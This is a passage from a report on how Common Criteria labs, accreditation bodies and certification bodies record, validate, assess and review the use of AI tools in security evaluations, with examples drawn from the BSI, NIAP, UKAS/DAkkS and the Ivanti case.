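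The laboratory also needs to keep rejected and repeated runs, so that nobody can file only the run that gave a pass. Software should record the runs as they happen, because a person filling in the record afterwards may leave out unfavourable ones.

A complete record of AI use contains pieces of source code, and sometimes an exploit, so it needs as much protection as the evidence. Certifiers may need to see the record, but the ETR should not reproduce it in full.

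### When a rerun gives another answer

Differences between runs are normal even with a tool as stable as the one that Ahola and colleagues tested. If an evaluation uses 200 labels, each with an independent 99% chance of coming out the same again, the chance that a rerun reproduces all of them is

0.99^200 ≈ 13%.

A reviewer who reruns the tool and gets a different answer should first use the record to check that the model, settings, prompt and passages were the same. If the prompt has changed, the two answers come from different tools. If everything matches, the record shows that the laboratory received the first answer and how the evaluator handled it. It doesn't show which answer is right, so the reviewer has to decide that from the evidence.

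In the example, the model might write a different script today, but that matters little because the laboratory has kept the script that the evaluator corrected and used. The reviewer can run that script against the same firmware and should get the same response from the router. If the response differs, the test result is in doubt.

Document checks have no saved script to rely on. If the tool originally found no contradiction in the design description but a rerun reports one, the reviewer reads the two passages. If they do contradict each other, the evaluator has to reconsider the verdict, however carefully the laboratory documented the first run. The laboratory can then help limit the damage by using the record to find every other evaluation that used the same model and prompt.

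Laboratories will often be unable to rerun an AI tool because providers retire hosted models. The record is then the only remaining account of the tool's part in the verdict. A laboratory that uses a downloaded model can archive the model file and the software that runs it.

### How long to keep it

Under the EUCC regulation as adopted in 2024, laboratories must securely keep all documents produced in connection with an evaluation for at least five years after the certificate is withdrawn. This broad wording seems to cover prompts, outputs and logs. A separate rule requires the laboratory to keep the applicant's documentation for five years after the certificate expires. Certificates normally last up to five years, so if the router receives one in December 2026 and it runs its full term, the laboratory should plan to keep the AI record until at least December 2036.

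Renewal can extend the retention period. When a certification body replaces a certificate with one of identical scope and longer validity, it must keep the old documentation for as long as the new. A laboratory whose earlier results support the new certificate would be wise to do the same. The Commission has since amended the regulation, so laboratories should check the retention periods in the current text.

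A laboratory should not rely on an AI provider to store its records for ten years, and should want the provider to delete them quickly to protect confidentiality. It therefore has to export each record at the time of use, in a format readable without the original tool. The Swedish rules also require procedures for backing up records, restoring them and destroying the backups. Those procedures need to cover AI logs, or an exploit for the router may remain on a forgotten backup after the laboratory has deleted the original.

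## What accreditation bodies require when AI is used

A laboratory's record of AI use protects a certificate only if outsiders examine it. The certification body checks the record when it reviews a particular evaluation, while the accreditation body assesses the whole laboratory, including its staff, methods and impartiality. Accreditation assessors may open the router's file, but only to see how the laboratory works.

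Certification bodies need accreditation too, under a different standard. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to the laboratory, which produces results, and ISO/IEC 17065 to the certification body, which reviews them and decides on the certificate. Blot (2024), in *Accreditation of ITSEFs and CBs for the EUCC Scheme*, cites the EU regulation's reason for this division, that testing and certification should be done by bodies that operate independently of each other. ENISA's *Technical Competence Requirements For CRA Notified Bodies* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 17065 also requires the people who review a report to be independent of the team that did the evaluation.

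### Which clauses apply to an AI tool

ISO/IEC 17025 dates from 2017 and has no clause on AI, so an assessor has to apply its general clauses. These are the most relevant ones:

| Clause | Subject | What it means for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Impartiality | Neither the tool nor its supplier may tilt results towards a client |
| 6.2 | Personnel | Evaluators can use the tool and recognise its errors |
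| 6.4 | Equipment | The laboratory controls the tool's version, settings and maintenance |
| 6.6 | External products and services | The laboratory answers for a model that it rents |
| 7.2.2 | Validation of methods | The laboratory shows beforehand that the tool can do the task |
| 7.7 | Validity of results | The laboratory keeps checking that the tool still works |
| 7.10 | Nonconforming work | The laboratory stops using a faulty tool and re-examines earlier results |

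The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements and Guidance for the Accreditation of Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2021) defines equipment as any hardware, software or other mechanism that supports an evaluation, which covers a language model. It also requires laboratories to install appropriate security patches on the software they use for testing. If a laboratory runs a model locally, this requirement can conflict with keeping a validated tool unchanged, because a patch to the software that runs the model may alter its answers. The laboratory has to install the patch and then revalidate the tool.

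Under ISO/IEC TS 23532-1, the supplement for Common Criteria laboratories, a supervisor observes each evaluator at work once a year, and evaluators need retraining when they take on new responsibilities, which arguably include approving AI drafts. During the yearly observation, the supervisor can also check, with little extra effort, whether the evaluator opens the passages a draft cites before approving it.

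The supplement's impartiality rules fit AI less well. They forbid an evaluator from both consulting on a product and helping to evaluate it, but they do not cover tools. A laboratory could sell the router's developer an AI check of its draft Security Target, then have different staff evaluate the router with the same tool. The tool would probably approve wording it had suggested. An assessor could still object under the general duty of impartiality.

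Suppliers can also have an interest in the result. The supplement requires the laboratory to be separate from product developers and anyone else who might unduly influence an evaluation. If a laboratory rents a model from the company whose product it is evaluating, or from one of that company's competitors, it should at least record the conflict and consider using another model.

### What the UKAS and DAkkS bulletins ask for

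Two bulletins explain how these general duties apply to AI. UKAS published the first in June 2025 and the second, jointly with its German counterpart, DAkkS, in March 2026. Neither adds requirements for accreditation, but when UKAS announced the first, it left open the possibility of formal requirements later. UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) describes the first bulletin as a guide for quality and technical managers and the joint one as broader guidance for senior leaders.

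Both bulletins restate laboratories' existing duty to tell their accreditation body about significant changes as early as possible. DAkkS counts the adoption of AI in conformity assessment as such a change. In its notification, the laboratory must describe the system, including its purpose, its technical approach and the data or knowledge behind it, and state where in the process it uses the system and how far it relies on it.

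A laboratory that rents a model can rarely say much about the model's training data. It can describe the standards, guidance and examples in its own document store, and state what it does not know about the training data.

In its 2025 bulletin, UKAS expects the laboratory to make someone responsible for deciding whether a tool is fit for purpose and authorising its use. The laboratory should also assess the possible effects of each system, including foreseeable misuse, and validate it as extensively as the application demands. It should then include the tool in internal audits and report regularly to top management on its performance.

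The amount of monitoring depends partly on how much the tool influences results. The laboratory should record the monitoring data so that trends are visible. If the tool catches 95% of planted defects in January and 85% in December, the decline may be obvious on a chart even though no single month looked alarming.

A laboratory must take a tool that gives questionable results out of service until it has corrected the tool and shown that it works. If the tool uses a hosted model, the laboratory cannot repair the model itself, but it can change its own prompts or search, or return to an earlier version of the model if the provider still offers one.

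Besides withdrawing the tool, the laboratory has to work out how the fault affected earlier results and, where necessary, notify clients and recall work. If the tool overlooked secondary management interfaces for six months, someone has to re-examine the evaluations from those months, including those of products that now hold certificates. This gives a laboratory a strong reason to keep good records, but also a reason to avoid looking closely for faults.

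UKAS also asks laboratories to publish how they use AI, how they have verified or validated its outputs, and how they monitor and revalidate it. Few Common Criteria laboratories appear to have done so, and atsec's 2023 policy mainly covers what its staff may not do.

Clients should have an accessible way to challenge an AI output, and someone not previously involved should decide the complaint or approve the decision. The procedure should also cover internal challenges from whistleblowers. Clients will mainly challenge fail verdicts they think are wrong, but the bulletin's general principles also give affected third parties the right to challenge. A laboratory applying those principles would therefore accept complaints from buyers and security researchers too.

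When an outside company operates the AI system, UKAS expects the laboratory to ensure that the company complies with all applicable requirements of the bulletin and the accreditation standard. This looks hard for a small laboratory, because one with twenty employees has little influence over a large AI provider. In practice, it can choose a provider with suitable contract terms, run its own model, or limit what it uses the provider's system for.

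DAkkS's part in the joint bulletin probably matters more for Common Criteria evaluation than UKAS's own guidance, because Germany issues Common Criteria certificates and the United Kingdom no longer does. But the joint bulletin does not repeat UKAS's detailed advice on withdrawing faulty tools or handling complaints, so a German laboratory has to work out what to do from ISO/IEC 17025 or borrow from UKAS. The two bodies intend to add case studies to the joint bulletin, which may help.

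### Degrees of reliance and the ban on delegating decisions

In the joint bulletin, UKAS and DAkkS distinguish three degrees of reliance on AI. The first, administrative support, has no effect on whether a product passes. The second, decision support, informs a person's judgement, so it requires competent staff, a validated tool and protection against automation bias. The third covers any attempt to delegate a decision to AI.

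The same software can fall into different categories depending on how it is used. Translating an email about meeting dates is administrative support, but translating the router's design description is part of the evaluation because a mistranslated sentence could hide a flaw. The laboratory therefore has to prevent staff from using the email translator on technical documents, either by instructing them or by restricting the software.

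A laboratory's label for a tool can also understate how much the tool decides. An agent might find 80 suspected flaws in the router, discard 70 as harmless and show the evaluator the other ten. The laboratory may call this decision support, but the evaluator never reviews the 70 that the agent discarded. The notification should describe that step as automated decision-making.

Under current accreditation frameworks, UKAS and DAkkS do not allow an AI system to carry out the final review or decide on conformity. Where a standard gives the certification decision to a competent person, an AI system may not make that decision, however accurate it is.

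The ban's effect on a laboratory's verdicts is less clear. The bulletin uses the terms of ISO/IEC 17000, which separates review and decision from the earlier work of selecting what to examine and determining the results. ENISA places evaluation, including testing and inspection, in that earlier work. On a strict reading, the ban therefore applies to the certification body's review and decision, and does not by itself stop a laboratory from letting a tool assign a pass to one work unit.

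The CEM closes most of this gap because it leaves verdicts to an evaluator who understands the evidence. A laboratory that let software assign verdicts would depart from the method in its scope of accreditation, even if the bulletin allowed it.

### An assessor visits a laboratory

No accreditation body appears to have published an account of assessing a Common Criteria laboratory's AI tool. The visit described here is invented, but it follows the format used by the US accreditation programme NVLAP. According to NIST's *NVLAP Common Criteria Testing* (2014), an on-site visit typically involves two assessors for two days, and takes place in the first renewal year and every two years after that. The assessors work through checklists, interview staff and review records.

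The laboratory uses a local language model to compare Security Targets with design documents. Before the visit, the assessors request the quality manual, the AI notification, the validation report, the risk assessment, training records and a list of every change to the tool. They also request the document, required by TS 23532-1, that maps each clause of the standard to the laboratory's own procedures. If that document doesn't mention the AI tool, they ask about the omission at the opening meeting.

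The assessors have four person-days for the whole laboratory, so they can follow only a few evaluations in detail. Good choices are evaluations where problems are likely, such as the first one after a model update and one in which a verdict changed late. The assessors select several statements from each Evaluation Technical Report and trace them back through the evaluator's changes to the model's original output. Then they check whether the validation report covers that exact model version and task.

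Under Canada's rules, an independent body must be able to determine from the records what work the laboratory did, and to agree with the verdict. This is a good test, and a log that contains only the accepted output would fail it.

In the interviews, the assessors ask evaluators which defects the tool tends to miss and who can withdraw it from use. NVLAP's assessors usually accept an answer such as "I would ask the technical manager". That is reasonable for administrative details, but an evaluator who approves the tool's output every day should know its weaknesses without asking. The assessors would learn more by giving the evaluator a short document with a planted omission and watching them review it with the tool.

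| What the assessors find | Probable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The laboratory changed models in March, but its validation covers only the old one | Nonconformity. The laboratory has to validate the new model and examine the evaluations done since March |
| The notification describes decision support, but logs show an evaluator approving 60 drafts in ten minutes | Nonconformity. The actual reliance is greater than the laboratory declared, and the human review is not effective |
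| The tool invented a citation, and the evaluator noticed and recorded it | No nonconformity. The check worked |
| Staff discovered that the tool skips appendices, and repaired it without looking at earlier evaluations | Nonconformity. The laboratory did not assess the effect on past results |
| A rerun gives a different answer from the one on file | Not a nonconformity in itself. The assessors ask whether the laboratory had measured this variation |
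| The tool misses 20% of planted defects, and the laboratory's own limit is 25% | Hard to call, because the standard gives no limit |

During a visit, assessors can check whether a laboratory follows sensible procedures, but they closely examine only a small sample of verdicts. Two years is also a long time between visits when a laboratory might change models several times a year. Prompt notification of such changes matters because it lets the accreditation body arrange an extra assessment.

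### Whether proficiency testing would notice a decline

Accreditation also includes proficiency testing, which checks a laboratory's results against an outside reference. In many fields, an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and compares their answers. Clause 7.7.2 of ISO/IEC 17025 covers proficiency testing. According to the accreditation body TTLABS (2024), a laboratory without access to a suitable programme is expected to take part in some other comparison between laboratories.

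The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs the US Common Criteria scheme, and each laboratory in it must successfully complete a commercial evaluation under NIAP's oversight every year. NVLAP (2018) increased the requirement from once every two years and introduced a points system modelled on the one for driving licences. NIAP gives a laboratory one point for a project management failure, three for a technicality such as a missing document, and five for a nonconformity such as a security-related issue or an inaccurate description of the product. A laboratory that reaches 12 points within its two-year accreditation period loses its accreditation for Common Criteria testing until it meets the terms for reinstatement. Points expire at the end of the period. NIST's *Common Criteria Testing LAP* (2013), updated in April 2025, still lists the system.

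In Canada, the certification body's oversight of real evaluations likewise satisfies clause 7.7.2. The certification body can observe a laboratory more closely or repeat more of its work. Prospective evaluators must also pass an exam.

Real evaluations test a laboratory on its actual work. NIAP gives points for the errors it notices and reports them to NVLAP each month, so a laboratory that becomes visibly careless should soon attract attention. But nobody knows the correct result in advance, so NIAP can miss errors, and it is least likely to notice a wrong pass with a convincing rationale.

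A laboratory that used AI to perfect its paperwork but examined the product less thoroughly could even improve its score, because complete, tidy reports would reduce the three-point technicalities. Four missing documents are enough for a suspension, whereas two security-related nonconformities bring only ten points.

A rough calculation shows how insensitive the system could be. Suppose that a laboratory makes ten serious errors in two years, that NIAP notices each one with a probability of 5%, and that the laboratory has no other points. Three noticed errors lead to a suspension, and the chance of that is about 1%. If a bad AI tool doubles the errors to 20, the chance becomes

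1 − (0.95^20 + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19 + 190 × 0.05² × 0.95^18) ≈ 7.5%.

The laboratory would make twice as many errors and still have a better than 90% chance of keeping its accreditation. The 5% is a guess, and the system would work better with a higher detection rate. NVLAP could also learn more from existing reports if NIAP recorded whether AI contributed to each problem.

A much more direct test would be a comparison in which several laboratories use their usual staff and tools to evaluate the same set of router documents, altered to include defects. The organiser would count the defects each laboratory missed and check whether laboratories that use the same model missed the same ones. This could still be possible with the small number of Common Criteria laboratories. European Accreditation's *Guidelines for the assessment of the appropriateness of small interlaboratory comparison* (2026)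 helps accreditation bodies decide when they can use comparisons organised by and among only a few laboratories.

### European, ISO and worldwide rules

The EUCC makes some of this guidance binding, though not specifically for AI. ENISA's *Accreditation of ITSEFs for EUCC* (2025) is a legal supporting document that interprets ISO/IEC 17025 for the scheme's laboratories, and national accreditation bodies must use it. ENISA's *Accreditation of CBs for EUCC* (2025) covers certification bodies. A laboratory or certification body that wants to depart from one of the scheme's supporting documents must justify the departure and get approval from the national cybersecurity authority. The certification body cannot issue a certificate until the authority has decided.

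The accreditation report also has to list the types of technology and evaluation technique in which the laboratory has proven its competence, as Porres explains. If a laboratory can apply a technique only with its AI tool, and the tool fails and is taken out of service, the laboratory no longer has the competence listed in the report. Assessors should ask for a demonstration without the tool before they add such a technique to the list.

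ISO's committee on conformity assessment, CASCO, has begun to mention AI in its standards. Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment*, compares three drafts from 2025:

- The final draft of ISO/IEC 17024, on certifying people, defines AI and allows it under conditions that include human oversight, validation, control of bias, and disclosure to candidates who interact with it.
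- The draft of ISO/IEC 17020, on inspection, treats AI as equipment and requires inspection bodies to define which AI-generated data they accept as evidence.
- The draft of ISO/IEC 17067, on certification schemes, deals with assessments done entirely by automated tools. It holds those who design, deploy or operate the tools responsible, and recommends that scheme owners be open about adopting them.

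None of these is the standard for laboratories or for product certification bodies. The draft on schemes comes closest to Common Criteria work, but it doesn't settle whom the buyer of a faulty product should approach if the model's developer, the laboratory and the scheme owner all share responsibility for an automated assessment.

The worldwide accreditation body, Global Accreditation Cooperation, appears to have published no position on AI. Its brochure *World Accreditation Day 2026* (2026) only lists the safe adoption of new technologies among the benefits of accreditation. The body replaced the two international accreditation organisations, ILAC and IAF, on 1 January 2026. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026), it operates a single arrangement under which countries recognise one another's accreditations,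 supported by peer evaluation. Until it publishes a position on AI, assessors in one country may examine an AI tool much more closely than assessors in another, even though each country accepts the other's accreditations.

### How accurate a tool has to be

This approach leaves accuracy undefined. UKAS asks only for the "required output accuracy", and the joint bulletin refers laboratories to more specific technical standards for the state of the art in accuracy and robustness. No such standard seems to exist for checking a Security Target or searching a router for vulnerabilities.

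Two laboratories could therefore use the same tool for the same task, one with a maximum miss rate of 5% and the other with 30%, and both could keep their accreditation. An assessor can and should ask the second laboratory to justify its limit. The limit may be justified if the laboratory's evaluators repeat the whole check anyway, but if they do not, the assessor still has no published figure to use as grounds for overruling it.

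Anastasopoulos, who works for an accreditation body, argues that CASCO's standards already govern AI through duties of competence, validation, oversight and accountability, and that rules about particular technologies would be a mistake. He is right about the general standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which covers everything from calibrating scales to testing software. A single error rate for all of that work would be meaningless, and a detailed AI clause written in 2017 would be useless today.

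But his argument only shows that the number does not belong in ISO/IEC 17025. A supplement for one field can be more specific without changing the general standard. ISO/IEC (1995) published a technical report that interpreted the laboratory rules of the time for software testing, including the validation of test tools, and TS 23532-1 already interprets the current rules for Common Criteria laboratories. A similar supplement on AI could specify, for each evaluation task, which kinds of defect a test must include and how many, what miss rate is acceptable when evaluators do not repeat the work, and which changes require a new test.

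Certification bodies would have to write much of the guidance on how much error is acceptable from an AI tool, because an accreditation body does not know how much risk a missed interface creates in a router. Until they do, each laboratory sets its own limit and has a commercial incentive to make it lenient.

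## How certification bodies review AI-assisted evaluations

Certifiers have the last chance to catch an AI error before a product receives its certificate. No scheme appears to have published an account of reviewing an AI-assisted evaluation. Existing procedures would determine what certifiers see, and Germany and the United States organise the review quite differently.

### Germany: review from the plan to the final report

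In Germany, the BSI's certifiers are involved before the evaluation starts. *Anforderungen an Antragsteller zur Anerkennung als Prüfstelle im Bereich Common Criteria* (2018), the BSI's rules for laboratories, requires the laboratory to submit an evaluation plan first. In the plan, the laboratory names the evaluators, explains why each is competent for the task, and outlines the tools for testing, vulnerability analysis and source code review. A laboratory that wants to use an AI agent on the router should therefore have to declare it in the plan. If the laboratory develops another method during the evaluation, it must agree the method with the developer, describe it in detail and validate it.

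BSI's *CC evaluation process 1.3* (2023) is a later edition of these rules, so some details may have changed. Its revision note mentions a clarification about evaluation activities outside the laboratory, a subject relevant to anyone using a hosted model.

The laboratory submits its results in stages, as individual reports on the different parts of the evaluation, each after an internal quality check. The certifier writes comments in a review log, and the evaluator must answer every one and, where necessary, repeat part of the evaluation. New versions of a report must mark the changes. Once the certifier has provisionally accepted all the individual reports, the laboratory submits the Evaluation Technical Report (ETR), which goes through the same review. The certifier therefore reviews all the laboratory's reports, but the 2018 rules do not specify how much of the developer's evidence the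 certifier must read or sample.

Between rounds of written review, certifiers and evaluators meet in workshops on design results, the test plan, cryptography and penetration tests. BSI expects evaluators to be able to explain the product, the evaluation and the results. These meetings are probably the certifiers' best chance to notice careless use of AI. An evaluator who has only approved a model's text about a router may be unable to explain why the router's second management interface needed no test.

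Certifiers can also attend tests and site audits, and the laboratory must arrange test dates with them four to six weeks ahead unless the dates are already in the agreed plan. Tests normally take place at the laboratory, with its own staff and tools, and the certifier must agree to any exception in advance. An agent whose model runs on a provider's servers seems to be such an exception, although the rules do not mention that case. BSI allows a laboratory to subcontract only part of the vulnerability assessment, such as one specific analysis. If an AI provider counts as a subcontractor, the laboratory could not hand the whole search for vulnerabilities to a hosted agent.

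BSI has three levels of escalation for poor reports. At the first, a certifier who finds many problems can stop reading and have the evaluator repeat the work, after a conversation to rule out misunderstandings. If the revisions are still unsatisfactory, BSI calls in the evaluator and the head of the laboratory, and eventually it can end the evaluation. This process protects certifiers from sloppy AI text but does much less against a fluent report that is wrong, because such a report attracts few comments.

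### The United States: review of the laboratory's report

According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), NIAP mainly reviews the finished evaluation. The laboratory submits a report on its evaluation activities. NIAP's validators check the report and supporting documents for technical accuracy and completeness, then write a summary confirming that the results are acceptable. The inspector general's account does not mention a sampling rule or validators attending tests.

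The inspector general examined this process because of two Ivanti products, Connect Secure and Policy Secure, which control remote and local access to networks. The laboratory searched public records for known vulnerabilities in early October 2023 and finished its reports on 15 December. On 10 January 2024 Ivanti disclosed two serious vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting, and by 8 February it had disclosed three more.

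NIAP noticed a problem and alerted the laboratory, which searched again on 6 February and partly retested the products with Ivanti's patches installed. Two days later Ivanti disclosed the fifth vulnerability and began replacing the patches, because attackers had found ways around the earlier fixes. NIAP certified both products on 23 February. Its officials told the inspector general that they had relied on the laboratory's statement that Ivanti had patched the vulnerabilities, and that they had not known about the fifth one or the replacement patches.

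The reviewers also accepted a badly chosen scope. Ivanti marketed Connect Secure as a virtual private network (VPN) but had it evaluated against the profile for network devices instead of the one for VPNs, so the certificate did not cover the product's main function. More than 97% of the products that NIAP listed as VPNs had been evaluated against a VPN profile, so the omission was unusual enough for a reviewer to question.

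Nothing suggests that AI played a part. But the certifiers accepted a statement about a search without repeating the search, and they would be in the same position if an AI tool had written it. Repeating the search themselves would fix this with little effort. The National Security Agency, which runs NIAP, agreed that NIAP would search public records itself before listing a product, and promised a procedure by the end of September 2025.

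Other schemes give certifiers different opportunities to review AI-assisted work. The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme's *Validator Observation Report-EAL 4* (2024) is a 36-page form with a separate checklist for each assurance class and another for the ETR. The scheme could easily add questions about AI to this form. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions* (2023) divides an evaluation into four milestones, from the Security Target to the final results. A laboratory that wants to test remotely must explain how it will keep control of the test environment and how certifiers could witness the tests.

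In Canada, the final results are due two weeks before the deadline for completing the evaluation. If a laboratory uses AI to submit twice as much text, the certifier still has only two weeks to review it.

### What certifiers could notice

A certifier who reads only the laboratory's reports will miss most of the AI errors that matter, because catching them requires access to the evidence, the test or the evaluator.

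| Problem | How a certifier could notice it |
|---|---|
| The tool invented a citation | By looking up the passage |
| A real passage does not support the claim | By reading the passage, not just confirming that it exists |
| The test script did something other than the report describes | By attending the test, or by comparing the script and log with the test plan |
| The evaluator approved a rationale without understanding it | By asking about it in a workshop |
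| The tool left out an interface | By comparing the report with a list of interfaces from another source |
| The laboratory reran the tool until it got a pass | From a complete record of all runs |
| The laboratory did not declare that it used AI | Usually not at all |

It would be useful for the certifier to choose a few work units after the reports arrive and request the complete record for each, including the model's original output and the warnings that the evaluator dismissed. The laboratory should not know in advance which ones will be chosen. Trying to detect AI-written text would be a poor use of the certifier's time, because an evaluator may have checked every word of an AI draft or copied an old rationale by hand without reading the new evidence.

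Review of AI-assisted evaluations works only if the laboratory has to declare its tools. BSI already requires the evaluation plan to outline them and the reports to name every evaluator and expert involved. Adding the model, its version and its task to these documents would take almost no extra work.

### What schemes have said about AI

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no published rule specifically on laboratories' use of AI from BSI, NIAP, France's ANSSI, Italy's ACN, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, ENISA or the CCRA's committees. Canada's 2023 instructions contain none either. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria program requirements and procedures for testing laboratories* (2025) is a separate document that took effect in May 2025, and Canadian laboratories should check it before adopting a tool. Even without a specific rule, laboratories' general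 duties to declare tools, protect evidence and justify verdicts still apply.

Most of what the schemes have announced concerns AI in products or in software development. At the 2026 ICCC in Rome, ANSSI and the company Serma were scheduled to present a French proposal on evaluating products that contain AI. Singapore's talk was about the competence of evaluators and certifiers. The agenda published by the users' forum (CCUF) for its joint session with the CCRA's development board listed technical communities and European rules, but no item on AI.

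BSI has gone further in rethinking certification, though not in regulating evaluators' tools. ICCC's *Certification Strategy of the Federal Office for Information Security*, the abstract of a talk by BSI, lists AI among the changes in software development that call for faster certification. BSI wants to shift attention from the individual product to the developer's process. Its final goal is to allow software updates without a laboratory or certification body if there is enough assurance in the process. No certifier would check such updates for AI errors, so the earlier assessment of the developer's process would have to be good enough to replace that review.

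### Italy's panel and ACN's argument

The Italian scheme has raised the subject most directly. Tiziano Inzerilli, who coordinates the Italian certification body OCSI, was to lead an hour-long panel at ICCC on 1 October 2026 called "AI Cybersecurity Evaluation – Risks and Opportunities". The panellists were Mirko Malacario of ACN, the Italian cybersecurity agency to which OCSI belongs; Yi Mao of atsec; Dan O'Loughlin of Qualcomm; and Naruki Kai of Japan's IPA, an editor of the standard on attack potential for deep learning.

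The ICCC panel's scope was the whole evaluation, including vulnerability analysis. Its abstract lists data protection, the loss of evaluators' skills and the reliability of AI-assisted analysis as risks. It also mentions the planned standards ISO/IEC 26160 and 25959 as responses to AI, although both deal mainly with products that contain AI. The abstract does not propose rules for laboratories.

Malacario was due to set out ACN's thinking in a talk the day before. According to its abstract, ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), AI will force certifiers to rethink their work, but roles, processes and activities will evolve rather than be replaced. This fits the accreditation bodies' position that a competent person must make the decision.

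The argument is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much of the checking people will still do. An evaluator's role could change from analysing a design to approving a model's analysis, which would remove most of the human check without changing the job title. Two other ACN officials, Gaetano Cavarretta and Massimiliano Orazi, gave the warning mentioned earlier that products are becoming too complex for people to analyse within a normal evaluation. If they are right, ACN will have to specify which parts of the analysis people must still be able to do themselves.

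### What happens when schemes disagree

CCRA countries recognize each other's certificates, so how much AI use one scheme allows affects buyers in the others. The CCRA covers evaluations against collaborative Protection Profiles, which international technical communities write, and other evaluations up to EAL2. Canada sometimes accepts products for evaluation at EAL3 or EAL4, but treats these evaluations as outside the CCRA's scope.

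Countries trust one another's certificates partly because of peer assessment. Before a country may issue recognised certificates, experts from other members observe its certification body doing real work, a procedure called shadow certification. Members' experts also reassess established certification bodies periodically. The EUCC similarly requires a peer assessment at least every five years for certification bodies that issue certificates at the "high" level.

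BSI requires laboratories to show peer assessors evaluation results and reports and to make evaluators available for interviews. The laboratory's contract with the developer must allow this access without a separate confidentiality agreement. An assessor could therefore ask to see how an AI tool contributed to a verdict. But peer assessors examine only a few evaluations, and a laboratory may have changed its AI model many times since their last visit.

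Suppose the router's certification body allows an AI agent to perform most of the vulnerability search, while a second country would require an evaluator to repeat that work. The second country would normally still recognise the certificate. It doesn't routinely receive the ETR, and the certificate has no entry for AI, so its officials may never learn about the difference in approach. If they do, they can raise it in the CCRA's committees or examine it at the next peer assessment. The arrangement allows a member to refuse a certificate if recognising it would conflict with the law that applies to that member, but disapproving of a method is not such a conflict.

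Procurement rules give governments more control than recognition does. US national security systems may use only commercial products that meet NIAP's requirements. NIAP keeps its own list of compliant products and the country that certified each one. The United States could in principle add a condition about AI to NIAP's requirements and still recognise foreign certificates. Developers would then face different rules in different markets, which mutual recognition is meant to prevent.

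The opposite danger is that developers choose whichever scheme scrutinizes AI use least, much as critics say they choose lenient laboratories. Mutual recognition was already under strain without AI. The Rome conference ended with a panel, led by a retired director of NIAP, on whether its problems are easing. As a modest first step, every public certification report could state which verdicts depended on AI and how the evaluator checked them. Other countries could then object to a specific practice instead of distrusting a whole scheme.

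### Machine-produced results that authorities already accept

Certification bodies have accepted some machine-produced results for years. NIAP requires a certificate from the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program, which the US standards agency NIST runs jointly with Canada. Software does most of the checking. The laboratory sends NIST's server a list of the algorithms and options the product supports. The server generates test inputs, the laboratory runs them through the product's cryptographic code and returns the outputs, and the server compares them with the correct answers.

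People still have to confirm that the router contains the code that passed the tests. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells evaluators that pointing to a certificate is not enough and that they must verify that every claimed implementation is present. A separate entropy assessment, which examines whether the source of random numbers is unpredictable enough, is still needed where the Protection Profile has requirements for random number generation. The automated tests mainly spare reviewers from marking thousands of answers. There seems to be no published figure for how many faulty implementations pass.

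NIST is also trying to automate part of its validation of whole cryptographic modules, which has suffered from long queues. Under this approach, laboratories submit their test evidence as structured data, so that software can find missing or inconsistent entries before a reviewer reads it. Laboratories still do the physical tests and much of the analysis, and reviewers still judge evidence that can't be checked against a fixed answer. Shorter queues would help, but NIST would also have to measure whether faulty modules pass more often. No such comparison appears to be public.

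FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, started a similar reform called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. Providers supply machine-readable evidence for a set of "key security indicators" instead of describing their security mainly in long documents. For example, a program can query a cloud service every day to check that all administrators need a second login factor. Independent assessors examine whether such queries measure what the provider claims, FedRAMP decides on the authorisation, and each agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

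FedRAMP granted the first pilot authorisations within months, while the older route often took more than a year. This is encouraging, but the pilot began with low-impact services and volunteer providers, and faster authorisation is not evidence that the programme misses fewer weaknesses. The Rome programme included a talk on OSCAL, NIST's machine-readable format for security documents, which suggests interest in bringing the same kind of data to the Common Criteria.

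### Why known answers are easier to accept

All three programmes rely on machines mainly where a test has a definite answer. A given message has only one correct hash under the SHA-256 algorithm, so if the router returns anything else, it has failed, and every competent laboratory will agree. NIST also chooses the test inputs and checks the outputs, so a laboratory can't drop the inputs that its client's product gets wrong.

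A question such as "Does this design description show that nobody can bypass the login?" has no answer key. Two good evaluators may disagree about it, and if a reliable answer already existed, the laboratory would not need the AI tool. A certifier therefore has to assess the reasoning and evidence, which takes much longer than comparing a numerical result with a known value.

A known-answer test checks only whether the outputs are correct for the inputs tested. The STMicroelectronics chip studied in TPM-Fail produced valid signatures, so a test of its outputs alone would have passed it even though its timing leaked the key. A certificate for an algorithm does not prove that the whole router is secure, and schemes generally do not treat it as proof.

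Certification bodies could still divide the roles as NIST does. They could keep a confidential collection of developer documents with planted defects, send a fresh selection to each laboratory that wants to use an AI tool, and mark the results themselves. They would still have no answer key for the next real router, but they would know from their own test how often the tool fails to detect a missing interface, instead of depending on the laboratory's figure.

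### Certifiers who use AI themselves

Certifiers have the same reasons as laboratories to use AI, including too much text to read in the time available. As of December 2026, no certification body appears to have published an account of doing so. The accreditation bodies' ban on delegating the final review or the decision would still allow tools that prepare the certifier's work.

Some uses look clearly worthwhile. A program could repeat the search for public vulnerabilities on the day of certification, which might have alerted NIAP to the fifth Ivanti flaw. A model could compare a new ETR with the laboratory's earlier reports and flag rationales reused from a different product. It could also suggest questions for a workshop. In each case the certifier can quickly check whatever the tool finds, and the normal review still takes place if it finds nothing.

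Using a model to judge whether the ETR supports its verdicts is riskier. If the certifier uses the same model as the laboratory, the certifier will probably miss many of the defects that the laboratory missed, and the reviewer's independence, which ISO/IEC 17065 requires, becomes a much weaker safeguard. If the developer also used that model to write the design description, one blind spot could affect the evidence, the evaluation and the review.

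Using a model from another supplier reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. The certifier should therefore know which model the laboratory used before deciding how to check its work, and should do some of the review without any model. For the router, the certifier could use the administrator's manual to list every way to log in before reading the laboratory's list of interfaces.

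## Who is accountable for a certificate

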